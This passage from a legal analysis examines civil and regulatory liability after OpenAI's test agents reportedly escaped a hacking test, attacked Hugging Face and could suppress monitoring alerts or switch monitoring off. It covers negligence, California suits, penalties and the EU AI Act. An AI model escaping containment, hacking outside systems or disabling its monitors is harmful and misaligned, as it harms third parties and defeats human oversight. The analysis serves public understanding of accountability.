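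## What can victims win in a civil suit without proving intent?

Most claims for damages do not depend on what a company knew or wanted. Someone harmed by an AI agent can usually win by showing that the company behind it was careless, and a few laws do not require even carelessness. Hugging Face would have a reasonable negligence claim against OpenAI on the facts now public. The laws that do not require fault fit the intrusion less well, because they mainly protect people who are injured or whose belongings are damaged.

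### Should courts stop looking for intentions?

AI programs do not have intentions in the way people do, so a law that requires intention for liability could leave everyone who uses them immune. In *The Law of AI Is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin propose that courts apply objective standards to the people and companies behind the programs. Under an objective standard, they are liable either for failing to act as a reasonable person would have, or for the harm itself, however careful they were.

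The Yale law professors Ayres and Balkin illustrate this with libel. An American public figure who sues for libel must prove actual malice, meaning that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The rule protects public debate, because fear of a lawsuit might silence people. A chatbot has no fear of lawsuits, so Ayres and Balkin see no reason to apply the rule when one falsely accuses a senator of a crime. They compare the chatbot to a defective product that many companies helped to make.

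A developer that had to pay for every false statement its chatbot made might still stop it from discussing politicians at all, and users would lose the true statements too. This objection is weak against liability for hacking, because nobody has a free speech interest in an agent breaking into a server.

Ayres and Balkin leave open whether the objective standard should be reasonable care or strict liability.

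### Negligence

A claimant in negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, fell short of it, and thereby caused a kind of harm that the law compensates. To decide whether a defendant fell short, American judges sometimes use a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank while nobody was aboard. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that it is careless to omit a precaution if

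cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of escaping during a test and causing a loss of $100 million. A monitoring system would cut that chance to 1%, which reduces the expected loss from $5 million to $1 million. The system therefore saves $4 million on average, and a developer that could have had it for $2 million was careless to go without. Other figures give other answers:

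| Cost of monitoring | Chance of escape with monitoring | Expected loss it prevents | Careless to omit it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 1% | $4 million | Yes |
| $2 million | 4% | $1 million | No |
| $4.5 million | 1% | $4 million | No |

In the last row, the total expected loss of $5 million is greater than the cost of monitoring, but monitoring would not prevent all of that loss.

Juries rarely get exact figures, and nobody knew the chance of an escape in July 2026. But OpenAI had already built its monitoring software, so using it would probably have cost little. Suppose running it on the tests would have cost $50,000 and an intrusion would cause $10 million in losses. Leaving it off would then have been careless if it would have cut the chance of an intrusion by more than half a percentage point.

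A claimant would also point to the restart of testing in early July. A complaint against OpenAI, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), alleges that the company took the compromised system offline on 5 July and resumed testing on 7 July. It alleges that agents then quickly built a new message board and were attacking Hugging Face on 10 July. Jurors might well ask why nobody found out what had gone wrong before testing resumed.

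OpenAI's best defence is that nobody could have foreseen the attack. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026) reports that the chief executive, Clément Delangue, called the intrusion "an unprecedented event", which supports that defence. It also reports that some security researchers instead blamed a badly configured test environment. That explanation is much better for a claimant, because misconfigured computers are a familiar problem. A claimant also needs to show only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, and a company that trains agents to hack can foresee that an escaped agent might hack somebody.

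Causation looks fairly easy to prove. OpenAI estimates that the software would have raised the alarm more than a day before the breach. Staff let the test continue after an earlier alert, so they might have ignored this one too, but OpenAI would probably not want to argue that.

### Employers and their software

A company must pay for harm that its employees carelessly cause at work. It would be enough for Hugging Face to show that an on-call engineer handled the June alert carelessly, even if no senior manager was at fault and nobody had a guilty mind.

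The rule does not cover the agents themselves. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of the law that US judges often follow, treats a computer program as its owner's tool, and a tool cannot commit a wrong for which its owner would be liable. Under Diamantis's proposal to treat algorithms as employees, Hugging Face could rely on the break-in itself and would not have to prove that any person was careless.

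A court would still have to decide whether the break-in fell within the agents' work. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who published the payroll details of nearly 100,000 colleagues, because he was pursuing a personal vendetta. OpenAI's agents were trying to pass the test that OpenAI had set them. That is closer to a delivery driver speeding to finish his round than to a vendetta, and employers are liable for the harm such a driver causes.

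### Product liability in the United States

Product liability lets an injured person sue the maker of a defective product, even if somebody else bought it. American lawyers distinguish a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from its intended design, from a design defect, which affects every item. The maker is liable for a manufacturing defect no matter how careful it was. For a design defect, most states require proof that a reasonable alternative design would have been safer, which is close to proving negligence.

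The distinction between manufacturing and design defects fits AI models badly, since every copy of a model is identical. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, sees a compelling case for classing inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make developers liable for it without proof of carelessness. But a developer could object that a model trained on the data the developer chose matches its design. A court that accepted this would again have to ask whether the developer's choice was reasonable.

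American judges also disagree about whether software is a product, although in 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot's design to proceed. Hugging Face would have a more basic problem, because product liability applies to companies that sell or distribute a product, and OpenAI had done neither with its research prototype. The assistant in the Australian gym case was available to the public, but the stranger it removed from the waiting list lost only a place in a fitness class.

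### The EU's new product rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market from 9 December 2026. It explicitly covers software, including AI software, but exempts free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The claimant does not have to prove carelessness.

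Because the developer holds the evidence, the directive also lets a court order the defendant to disclose what is relevant once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety rules or obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

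These terms are generous, but only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses. They can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for work and data used for professional purposes. A family whose AI assistant deletes its photographs could therefore recover the cost of restoring them, but a small business whose agent deletes its accounts could not. Hugging Face could not have claimed under the directive because it is a company. A maker is also not liable for a product it never marketed or put into service.

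Australia has a similar scheme, and its consumer law has long listed computer software as goods. It is less clear whether the UK's Consumer Protection Act 1987 covers software supplied on its own.

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 for claims based on fault, would have helped some of the victims whom the product rules leave out. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. A European company hacked by an agent must therefore rely on its own country's negligence law, which may give it no right to see the developer's logs before trial.

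### Strict liability for dangerous activities

Someone who blasts rock near houses must pay for the damage even if she took reasonable care. American courts apply strict liability to a few such activities, which they call abnormally dangerous. The activity must create a serious risk of physical harm that reasonable care cannot remove, and it must be uncommon, so the rule does not cover driving.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, argued in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts should add the training and deployment of some advanced AI systems to the list. His main reason is that negligence law deals only with precautions that a court can identify and assess. A jury can decide whether a company should have switched on its monitoring software, but it cannot sensibly decide whether the company should have spent another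 year on alignment research, or whether it should have built the model at all. If the developer must pay for all the harm whether or not it was negligent, it has a reason to make those decisions well itself.

Strict liability also gives developers a reason to look for cheaper precautions, as the last row of the table above shows. A developer that omits monitoring because it costs $4.5 million is not careless, so under negligence law the victims bear the losses. The developer also has little reason to look for a cheaper system, since finding one could make it liable. Under strict liability, it bears the expected loss of $5 million and would benefit from finding a system that costs $1 million. It would also gain nothing in court by remaining ignorant of a danger.

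Ryan Calo told Axios that, as the law stands, a court that regards AI as useful to society probably won't hold its makers strictly liable. An older statement of the American rule on strict liability tells judges to weigh an activity's value to the community. Blasting is still a standard example of an activity that brings strict liability, because few people need it done near their homes. Calo thinks negligence law can still push companies towards better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

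An economic argument also supports Calo's side. Herbosch notes that some AI systems benefit people the developer cannot charge. If the developer has to pay for all the harm but cannot charge for all the good, it may build too few useful systems. This is a good reason to hesitate before imposing strict liability on the developer of a free medical assistant, but a much weaker reason to spare a company that runs a hacking test with safeguards switched off, since such tests are uncommon and mainly benefit the company.

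Calo is probably right about the courts, and Weil's proposal has a better chance in a legislature. Even a judge who accepted Weil's argument would have trouble applying it to Hugging Face, which suffered no physical harm. Precedent in other common-law countries is even less favourable. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), English judges held a mill owner strictly liable when his reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. Later judges confined the rule to interests in land, and the High Court of Australia abolished it in 1994 in favour of negligence.

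### Civil claims under the hacking laws

Anybody who suffers damage or loss from a violation of the CFAA can sue for compensation and an injunction, usually once the losses reach $5,000 within a year. A claimant faces a lower standard of proof than a prosecutor but must prove the same elements of the violation, so Hugging Face would also lack evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the access. It could not rely on carelessness instead, because the Act expressly rules out civil claims for negligent design of software. Claimants have two years to sue, which gives Hugging Face until July 2028.

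California's computer crime law also allows civil suits, and most violations require only that the defendant acted "knowingly". In these suits, the law attributes a child's hacking to the parents, but it has no similar rule for software and its owner.

A newer Californian law, in force since 1 January 2026, bars one defence without creating a new claim. Under section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system "autonomously caused the harm". The claimant must still prove whatever the underlying law requires, such as carelessness or knowledge, and the defendant may still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that someone else was partly to blame. The section will matter most in negligence cases, where a developer might otherwise argue that the agent's decision broke the causal link between the developer's carelessness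 and the harm.

### The suit to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again

On 29 September 2026 a non-profit group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the intrusion. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face*, CNBC reported that the suit appeared to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems. LASST is asking for an injunction rather than damages. An injunction is a court order that a defendant must obey or risk punishment for contempt.

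LASST relies on California's Unfair Competition Law because the state's computer crime law lets only the owners or lessees of the affected computers or data sue. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a claimant can challenge a business practice because it breaks some other law. Private claimants can obtain injunctions and the return of money, but not damages.

They must also have lost money or property themselves. LASST says its staff diverted dozens of hours from other projects to brief regulators, civil society and the public about the incident. In 2023 the California Supreme Court let a doctors' association sue the insurer Aetna under the same law after it diverted staff time to oppose one of Aetna's policies, so LASST has a respectable argument that it meets this requirement.

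It will be harder to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports the allegation that employees or officers caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* quotes LASST's view that OpenAI "straightforwardly violated California law", but the evidence described so far does not make the violation look straightforward. LASST can show that staff had seen agents escape, but not that anyone knew they were inside Hugging Face. Section 1714.46 does not help LASST here, since OpenAI can deny knowledge without blaming the agents' autonomy. LASST also argues that OpenAI's practices were unfair even if they were lawful, because outsiders bore the cost of its unsafe decisions.

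The proposed order has a similar weakness. It would forbid OpenAI from "knowingly accessing or causing to be accessed" other people's computers without authorisation, whether directly or through its agents. OpenAI says it did not know about the July attack until it was over, so the attack might not have violated such an order. LASST also asks for a general ban on unlawful and unfair practices, but judges dislike orders that merely tell a defendant to obey the law. It would be more useful to order OpenAI to keep monitoring software running during hacking tests and to stop a test when an agent reaches the internet, because a court could check whether OpenAI had complied.

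LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, told Lotz he hopes an injunction would lead OpenAI and the rest of the industry to change how they develop models. To get an injunction, LASST must also show that the danger continues. Its complaint lists other incidents, including an attack in May on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". The court had not ruled by early October.

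### Compensation and punitive damages

Compensation is meant to put the victim where it would have been without the wrong. For Hugging Face, that would mean the cost of investigating the attack, replacing credentials and rebuilding servers, and perhaps compensation for lost business.

American juries can add punitive damages to punish a defendant, as a Florida jury did in 2025 in a case over Tesla's driver-assistance software, but these damages depend on the defendant's state of mind. In California a claimant must prove oppression, fraud or malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than for the rest of the claim. Malice includes despicable conduct in "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's rights or safety, so ordinary carelessness is not enough. A company owes punitive damages only if an officer, a director or a manager with real authority over its policies took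 part in, authorised or later approved the conduct. If a junior engineer dismissed the June alert, Hugging Face could win compensation but not punitive damages. It would have a better chance of winning both if an executive had read the warnings and ordered the tests to continue.

The US Supreme Court has also said that punitive damages should seldom reach ten times the compensation. If Hugging Face proved losses of $3 million, the punitive award would probably have to stay below $30 million. English courts award punitive damages much more rarely, mainly against abusive officials and defendants who calculated that they would profit from a wrong. Hoping for a better test score probably would not count as such a calculation.

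### Why Hugging Face did not sue

Hugging Face, the obvious claimant, has not sued. Delangue instead asked OpenAI to publish the full records of what its agents had done and to commit $100 million worth of computing power to help Hugging Face's users build cyber defences. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, likens these requests to an invoice. OpenAI had agreed to neither request by 27 July. Four days later, Delangue said the two companies were having "good conversations".

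In *Hugging Face Doesn’t Want to Sue OpenAI. It Does Want $100 Million*, Novak (2026) took Delangue to be hinting that his company was too small to fight the leading AI developers in court. Whitmer has referred more vaguely to "structural reasons". Size may be less of an obstacle now, because Nvidia announced in September that it would buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion, according to ABC11's *Nvidia is buying AI startup that was hacked by OpenAI models* (2026). But Nvidia may be reluctant to sue OpenAI, a big customer that depends on its chips.

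Delangue may also have asked for more than a court would give him. Cleaning up after the agents may cost far less than $100 million, and no judge would order OpenAI to give Hugging Face's users computing power. The bargain could suit both companies and still leave other people worse off, because a private deal sets no precedent and nobody else learns how a court would have judged OpenAI's precautions.

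### Losses that fall between the rules

Courts are reluctant to make negligent defendants pay for pure economic loss, which is financial loss without any injury or property damage. After a huge gas leak near Los Angeles in 2015, thousands of residents moved out and local shops lost their customers. In 2019 the California Supreme Court held that the shops could not recover their lost income from the gas company, partly because there was no obvious place for liability to stop. For example, the residents' hairdressers had lost money, and so had the hairdressers' suppliers.

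Hugging Face could reply that the agents interfered with its own servers, which is closer to property damage, although courts disagree about whether data counts as property. Its customers would be in the same position as the shops. A start-up that lost a week's sales because it could not download a model while Hugging Face rebuilt its systems would probably recover nothing from OpenAI. Most of the harm that agents do through computers is likely to be financial, so this rule could exclude more victims than any argument about intent. German and English law are similarly restrictive, while French law is more generous.

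Victims may also struggle to show who caused the harm. Suppose a hospital's agent sends patients' records to a stranger because the developer trained it badly, the hospital gave it too much access and a nurse typed a vague instruction. A court might assign 50% of a $10 million loss to the developer, 40% to the hospital and 10% to the nurse. If each defendant is liable for the whole loss, as California law provides for economic losses, the patients can collect all $10 million from the developer, which can then seek the other defendants' shares from them. Some rules instead limit each defendant to its own share, so the patients would lose $4 million if the hospital were bankrupt. Anat Lior told Axios that the leading developers are often best placed to bear most of the responsibility, but that companies that host or deploy a model may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm.

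Sometimes it is uncertain whether a precaution would have worked. Herbosch compares this to medical negligence, where a patient might have died even with the right treatment. If monitoring would have had a 60% chance of stopping an attack, a court will normally find that the lack of monitoring caused the harm and award full damages. If the chance was 40%, the victim gets nothing, except in places that compensate for a lost chance, where the award would be 40% of the loss.

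A victim who is also a customer may have signed away most of the claim. Software contracts often limit the supplier's liability to the fees paid over the previous year. A firm that pays $20,000 a year for an agent and loses $3 million when the agent deletes its database would recover less than 1% of its loss. These limits do not bind victims who never agreed to them, and the new EU directive prevents companies from using them against the people it protects.

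In the Hugging Face case a contract might even help the victim, because OpenAI was Hugging Face's customer. Website terms usually forbid customers from breaking in, and a claimant can generally win damages for breach of contract without proving fault. OpenAI would reply that it had not agreed to anything on behalf of its test agents. The contract claim is untested, but it avoids having to prove intent and the rule on pure economic loss.

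### Harm larger than the company

No court can collect more than the defendant has. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion runs an agent with a 1% chance of causing $50 billion of harm. The expected harm is $500 million, but the firm can lose only its $1 billion, so its own expected loss is $10 million, or 2% of the total. Other people bear the remaining $490 million.

This weakens the firm's incentive to take precautions. A safeguard that cost $50 million and halved the risk would prevent $250 million of expected harm, so the firm ought to buy it. But a firm that cared only about its own money would not, because the safeguard would save it only $5 million. Strict liability does not solve the problem, because no liability rule can make a firm pay more than it has. The largest developers have far more than $1 billion, but a start-up using a downloaded model may have almost nothing, and the harm from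 a large enough catastrophe would exceed any developer's assets.

Weil would make companies pay earlier, when a failure does limited damage but could have done far more. If an accident that cost its victims $10 million had a one in 500 chance of costing $50 billion, the developer also exposed the world to $100 million of expected harm, from a disaster for which no court could have made it pay in full. Weil would let courts award punitive damages to cover that amount, even without malice or recklessness. The idea is clever, but judges would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that never happened. The proposal also conflicts with California's requirement of malice, and in this example the punitive award would be ten times the compensation.

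### Compulsory insurance

Lawmakers could also require developers to carry insurance, as most countries require of drivers. If the same $1 billion firm had to buy $9 billion of cover, victims could collect up to $10 billion. The insurer would charge at least $90 million for a 1% chance of paying out $9 billion, so the firm would bear about $100 million of the expected loss instead of $10 million. It would also have a reason to buy the safeguard, provided the insurer checked its precautions and lowered the premium accordingly. In the nineteenth century, companies that insured steam boilers also inspected them.

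Even then, the firm would bear only a fifth of the $500 million, and cover for the whole $50 billion would be very hard to find. Insurers prefer losses that are frequent, independent and easy to predict from past claims. Agents have a short claims history, and thousands of customers may run copies of one model, so a single flaw could hit all of them at once. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that several insurers, including W. R. Berkley, had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A law that requires cover nobody sells in effect bans the activity. Some people would welcome that for the most dangerous experiments, but a legislature should make that decision openly.

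The insurance system for American nuclear plants is a possible compromise. Each operator must buy about $500 million of private insurance, and if an accident costs more, all the operators contribute to a fund of roughly $16 billion. Above that, the operators' liability ends and Congress decides what to do. A similar pool would give AI developers a reason to monitor one another's safety, since each would help pay for the others' accidents. It would also limit what victims could claim after the worst accidents, which are the ones that most worry Weil.

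## What can regulators and attorneys general impose?

California has sued OpenAI, though Hugging Face has not. Attorneys general and regulators seldom have to prove that anybody intended the harm. Under some laws they only have to prove that a company broke a rule, but the EU's AI Act allows fines only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. Even when a company can be liable without fault, fault usually affects how much it has to pay.

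### California's suit against OpenAI

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the business it controls, OpenAI Group PBC. His complaint also lists "Does 1-100", placeholders for people or companies that the state may identify later.

The first claim is under the Unfair Competition Law, which LASST also uses. As Xinhua explains, the law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Courts disagree about the exact test for an unfair practice, but they often weigh its harm against its usefulness. Unlike LASST, the attorney general does not have to show that he lost money.

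Bonta does not have to prove intent under the Unfair Competition Law itself. But if he relied on California's computer crime law to show that OpenAI's conduct was unlawful, he would have to prove knowledge, as LASST must. The allegation that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices is easier to prove, because a company can mislead people with a statement it sincerely believes. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) reports one such allegation, that OpenAI did not set up the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, the company's published policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI might answer that its assurances concerned the products it sells, or that nobody would read them as a promise about every experiment.

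Bonta also points to OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and switch monitoring off (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The disclosure is good evidence that the monitoring was weak, but it is less useful for showing that an assurance was misleading when OpenAI gave it, unless the weakness already existed then.

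The second claim is public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right shared by the public, such as a factory covering a town in smoke. The agents attacked particular companies, so OpenAI could argue that any wrong was private. Bonta contends that OpenAI's practices endanger critical infrastructure, institutions and the public, and the complaint alleges that any product relying on a computer or an internet connection could be at risk. A judge may find this too broad, since it could make any software company liable for public nuisance if its carelessness exposes other people's computers to attack.

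California courts have applied public nuisance law broadly before. In 2017 an appeals court held three companies liable for lead paint in houses built before 1951, and ordered them to help pay for making the houses safe. But it required proof that the companies had known of the danger when they promoted the paint. If a judge required the same of OpenAI, Bonta would need evidence that its staff knew of the general hazard, but not that they knew of the attack itself. A judge might accept proof of carelessness instead, because OpenAI ran the dangerous activity itself rather than selling something that others used.

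Bonta wants civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, restitution, and disgorgement, which is the surrender of profits. Restitution returns money to the people who paid it, perhaps subscribers who relied on OpenAI's safety claims. Disgorgement takes away a company's gain even if nobody can be repaid, and California law has expressly let the attorney general seek it in these cases since 2024. OpenAI did not obviously earn anything from the break-in, so Bonta would have to trace some of the company's revenue to misleading statements, or its savings to missing safeguards.

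OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He said it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from their instructions. He also complained that California had singled the company out, and said OpenAI wanted safety standards for the whole industry.

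That objection has some basis. A few days earlier, four non-profit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites incidents at more than one developer, including a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to the Philadelphia police about an unsolved murder. But an attorney general can choose whom to sue first. The groups are asking for an injunction, and as private claimants they could not collect civil penalties.

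A judge will probably decide the unfair competition claim without a jury. The California Supreme Court held in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury under this law, even when the government seeks penalties.

### How many violations is one attack?

A single $2,500 penalty is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size, but the total depends on what the judge counts as one violation. The figures below are illustrations, not California's calculation. They assume the maximum penalty and count every violation against both defendants.

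| What counts as one violation | Number | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The attack on Hugging Face as a whole | 1 | $5,000 |
| Each loss of control that OpenAI acknowledged | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each recorded action by the agents | 17,600 | $88 million |
| Each customer misled about safety, if there were a million | 1,000,000 | $5 billion |

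The statute does not define a violation, and judges have counted different things in different cases. In 1973 the California Supreme Court counted the customers whom door-to-door encyclopaedia sellers had deceived, rather than the sellers' false statements. In a case against the retailer Overstock over misleading price comparisons, the courts counted days. When California sued Johnson & Johnson over its marketing of pelvic mesh implants, the courts counted brochures and other communications. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million in that case, at $1,250 per violation.

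Counting agents would be new and hard to justify, because the number that joined depended partly on how many copies of its model OpenAI happened to be running. A company could do the same damage with one very capable agent and owe only $2,500. Earlier cases give much more support to counting misled customers. The allegations about OpenAI's public statements could therefore bring the state far larger penalties than the hacking, although Bonta would first have to show how many Californians the statements reached.

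The OpenAI Foundation could also argue that it ran no tests and sold no products. If the judge agreed, every figure in the table would be halved.

The judge must then choose an amount up to the maximum. Under the statute, judges should consider how serious and persistent the misconduct was, the defendant's wealth and whether it acted wilfully. Evidence about OpenAI's state of mind would therefore matter here even if the state could win without it. The US and Californian constitutions also prohibit excessive fines.

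Penalties can fall far below the theoretical maximum. In 2025 Australia's Federal Court penalised a pathology company, Australian Clinical Labs, for failing to protect patients' data from hackers. The court treated the failure as a separate breach for each of more than 223,000 people. At up to A$2.22 million a breach, the maximum was almost A$500 billion. The court approved an agreed total penalty of A$5.8 million, part of which was for the company's slow response to the hack.

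### What a court could order OpenAI to do

A court order could affect OpenAI more than the penalties would. California wants the court to stop the practices it calls unlawful and to require OpenAI to abate the nuisance, or remove the danger. OpenAI has said that it is building more isolated test environments, restricting internet access and adding monitoring, and it may argue that an order is now unnecessary. But a company can reverse voluntary improvements when a deadline approaches. If an injunction required them, reversing them would be expensive, because a defendant that intentionally violates an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law owes up to $6,000 for each violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately.

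The order would have to be specific. In 2018 a federal appeals court threw out an order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonably designed" data security programme, because the order did not tell the company what to do. That decision does not bind a judge in California, but OpenAI would make the same objection to an order that demanded only adequate safeguards.

Even an order to monitor every test might not be specific enough. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that METR told Congress that many leading developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they test. If agents can suppress alerts, a judge might reasonably require a named person with the power to stop a test, an alert system the agents cannot access, and regular outside audits.

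In August, the attorneys general of 15 states called on OpenAI to halt its internal hacking tests immediately, Kanchwala reports. They had no court order, so OpenAI was free to refuse. A judge would probably hesitate to ban the tests altogether, because developers use them to find out how dangerous a model is before releasing it.

### Alabama and the Federal Trade Commission

Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, has not gone as far as Bonta. He has used a subpoena to investigate what he called OpenAI's "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", but he is relying on consumer protection law. That law is hard to apply to an internal experiment because Marshall would need to connect the test to consumers, for example through assurances that OpenAI gave them. Many states' consumer laws also require a knowing or wilful violation for a penalty, though not for an injunction.

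The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection regulator, has a similar problem. It enforces a federal ban on unfair or deceptive practices, and some experts Johnson interviewed thought it could treat unauthorised hacking by agents as such a practice. The FTC has confirmed it is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, according to reports collected in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

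The FTC does not have to prove intent either. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC pursue an unfairness claim against the hotel group Wyndham, whose weak security had allowed criminals to steal guests' card details. That case involved harm to the company's own customers. The FTC would have to go beyond it to treat harm to Hugging Face as an injury to consumers, so a claim that OpenAI deceived its customers may again be easier.

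The FTC usually cannot fine a company for its first unfair or deceptive practice, and the Supreme Court held in 2021 that the agency could not use its main injunction power to recover money for consumers. It usually issues an order instead, often lasting 20 years, which may require audits and a new safety programme. If the company breaks the order, it can owe more than $50,000 for each violation. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019, largely because the FTC accused it of violating a 2012 privacy order. A first FTC case might therefore cost an AI developer little, but would expose it to much larger penalties if it broke the resulting order.

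### Penalties in the frontier AI laws

California and New York have also passed laws aimed at the largest AI developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, 400 times the maximum under the Unfair Competition Law. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, which apply to developers of very large models with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, avoid misleading statements about it and report critical safety incidents to the state.

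The Hugging Face intrusion fits this law badly. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Act defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. If OpenAI ignored its Preparedness Framework, as Bonta alleges, that looks closer to a violation, because the Act penalises a developer for not following its own framework. OpenAI would reply that the Act addresses catastrophic risks and this event was much smaller.

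The title page of California's complaint cites only the unfair competition and nuisance statutes, so Bonta does not appear to be asking for the newer law's $1 million penalties. He could still use a breach of that law as evidence of an unlawful practice.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, too late to cover the events of July. It allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature had approved $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated lower amounts before signing. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, whereas California usually gives them 15 days.

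### What the European Commission can do

Under *Article 88* of the EU's AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the rules for providers of general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT. It has entrusted this work to its AI Office. Under *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but only if the provider broke the rules "intentionally or negligently".

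Negligence fits these cases much better than the intentional access that American hacking law requires. If the Act covers OpenAI's test, the Commission could rely on the fact that monitoring software was left off, and would not have to show that anybody knew about the attack. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving incomplete or misleading answers to an information request, which ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models* lists as a separate ground. If OpenAI answered the Commission as sparingly as California says it answered Bonta's subpoena, it could face a fine for that alone.

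Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses can be fined. Withdrawing a popular model from the EU could easily cost a company more than the fine. But withdrawal would do little about the July attack, because OpenAI never released the model responsible and has already deactivated it.

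The Commission has not yet opened formal proceedings. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found the documents volunteered by OpenAI and Anthropic insufficient and sent both companies requests for information. Among other things, it asked whether their models run in environments the models cannot escape. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that formal investigations could begin that month or slip to January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies.

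### Does the AI Act cover a test that escapes?

The companies' best argument is that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to such activity, according to Bot Mutiny. He called it a stretch to say that an agent has been put into service because it escaped during development. The European Commission's guidance supports his reading, since it applies the rules to providers that place general-purpose models on the EU market.

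An unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The comparison is a good argument for regulating laboratories, but it does not show that the Act already does so. A statute that covers only the sale of medicines would not apply to a laboratory just because a leak from it harmed the public.

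The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which in the Act means trials that a company deliberately runs outside the laboratory. That exception probably does not apply here, because OpenAI was trying to keep its test inside a laboratory, even though the agents got out.

A more promising argument, which Stanciuc attributes to people familiar with the matter, is that the incidents could amount to a failure to assess risk during internal research. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce the risks those models pose, and under the Commission's guidelines a model's life begins with its main training run. If OpenAI later sold a model developed from the one it tested, the Commission could ask whether the company had properly assessed the model's risks from the start. Scannell probably has the stronger argument for a prototype that never reaches the market.

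OpenAI could argue that a fine for its conduct in July would be retroactive. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the article on fines took effect only on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the attack. The Commission would have a stronger case for fining failures that continued into August, or inadequate answers to its October questions.

### Fining a company without finding the culprit

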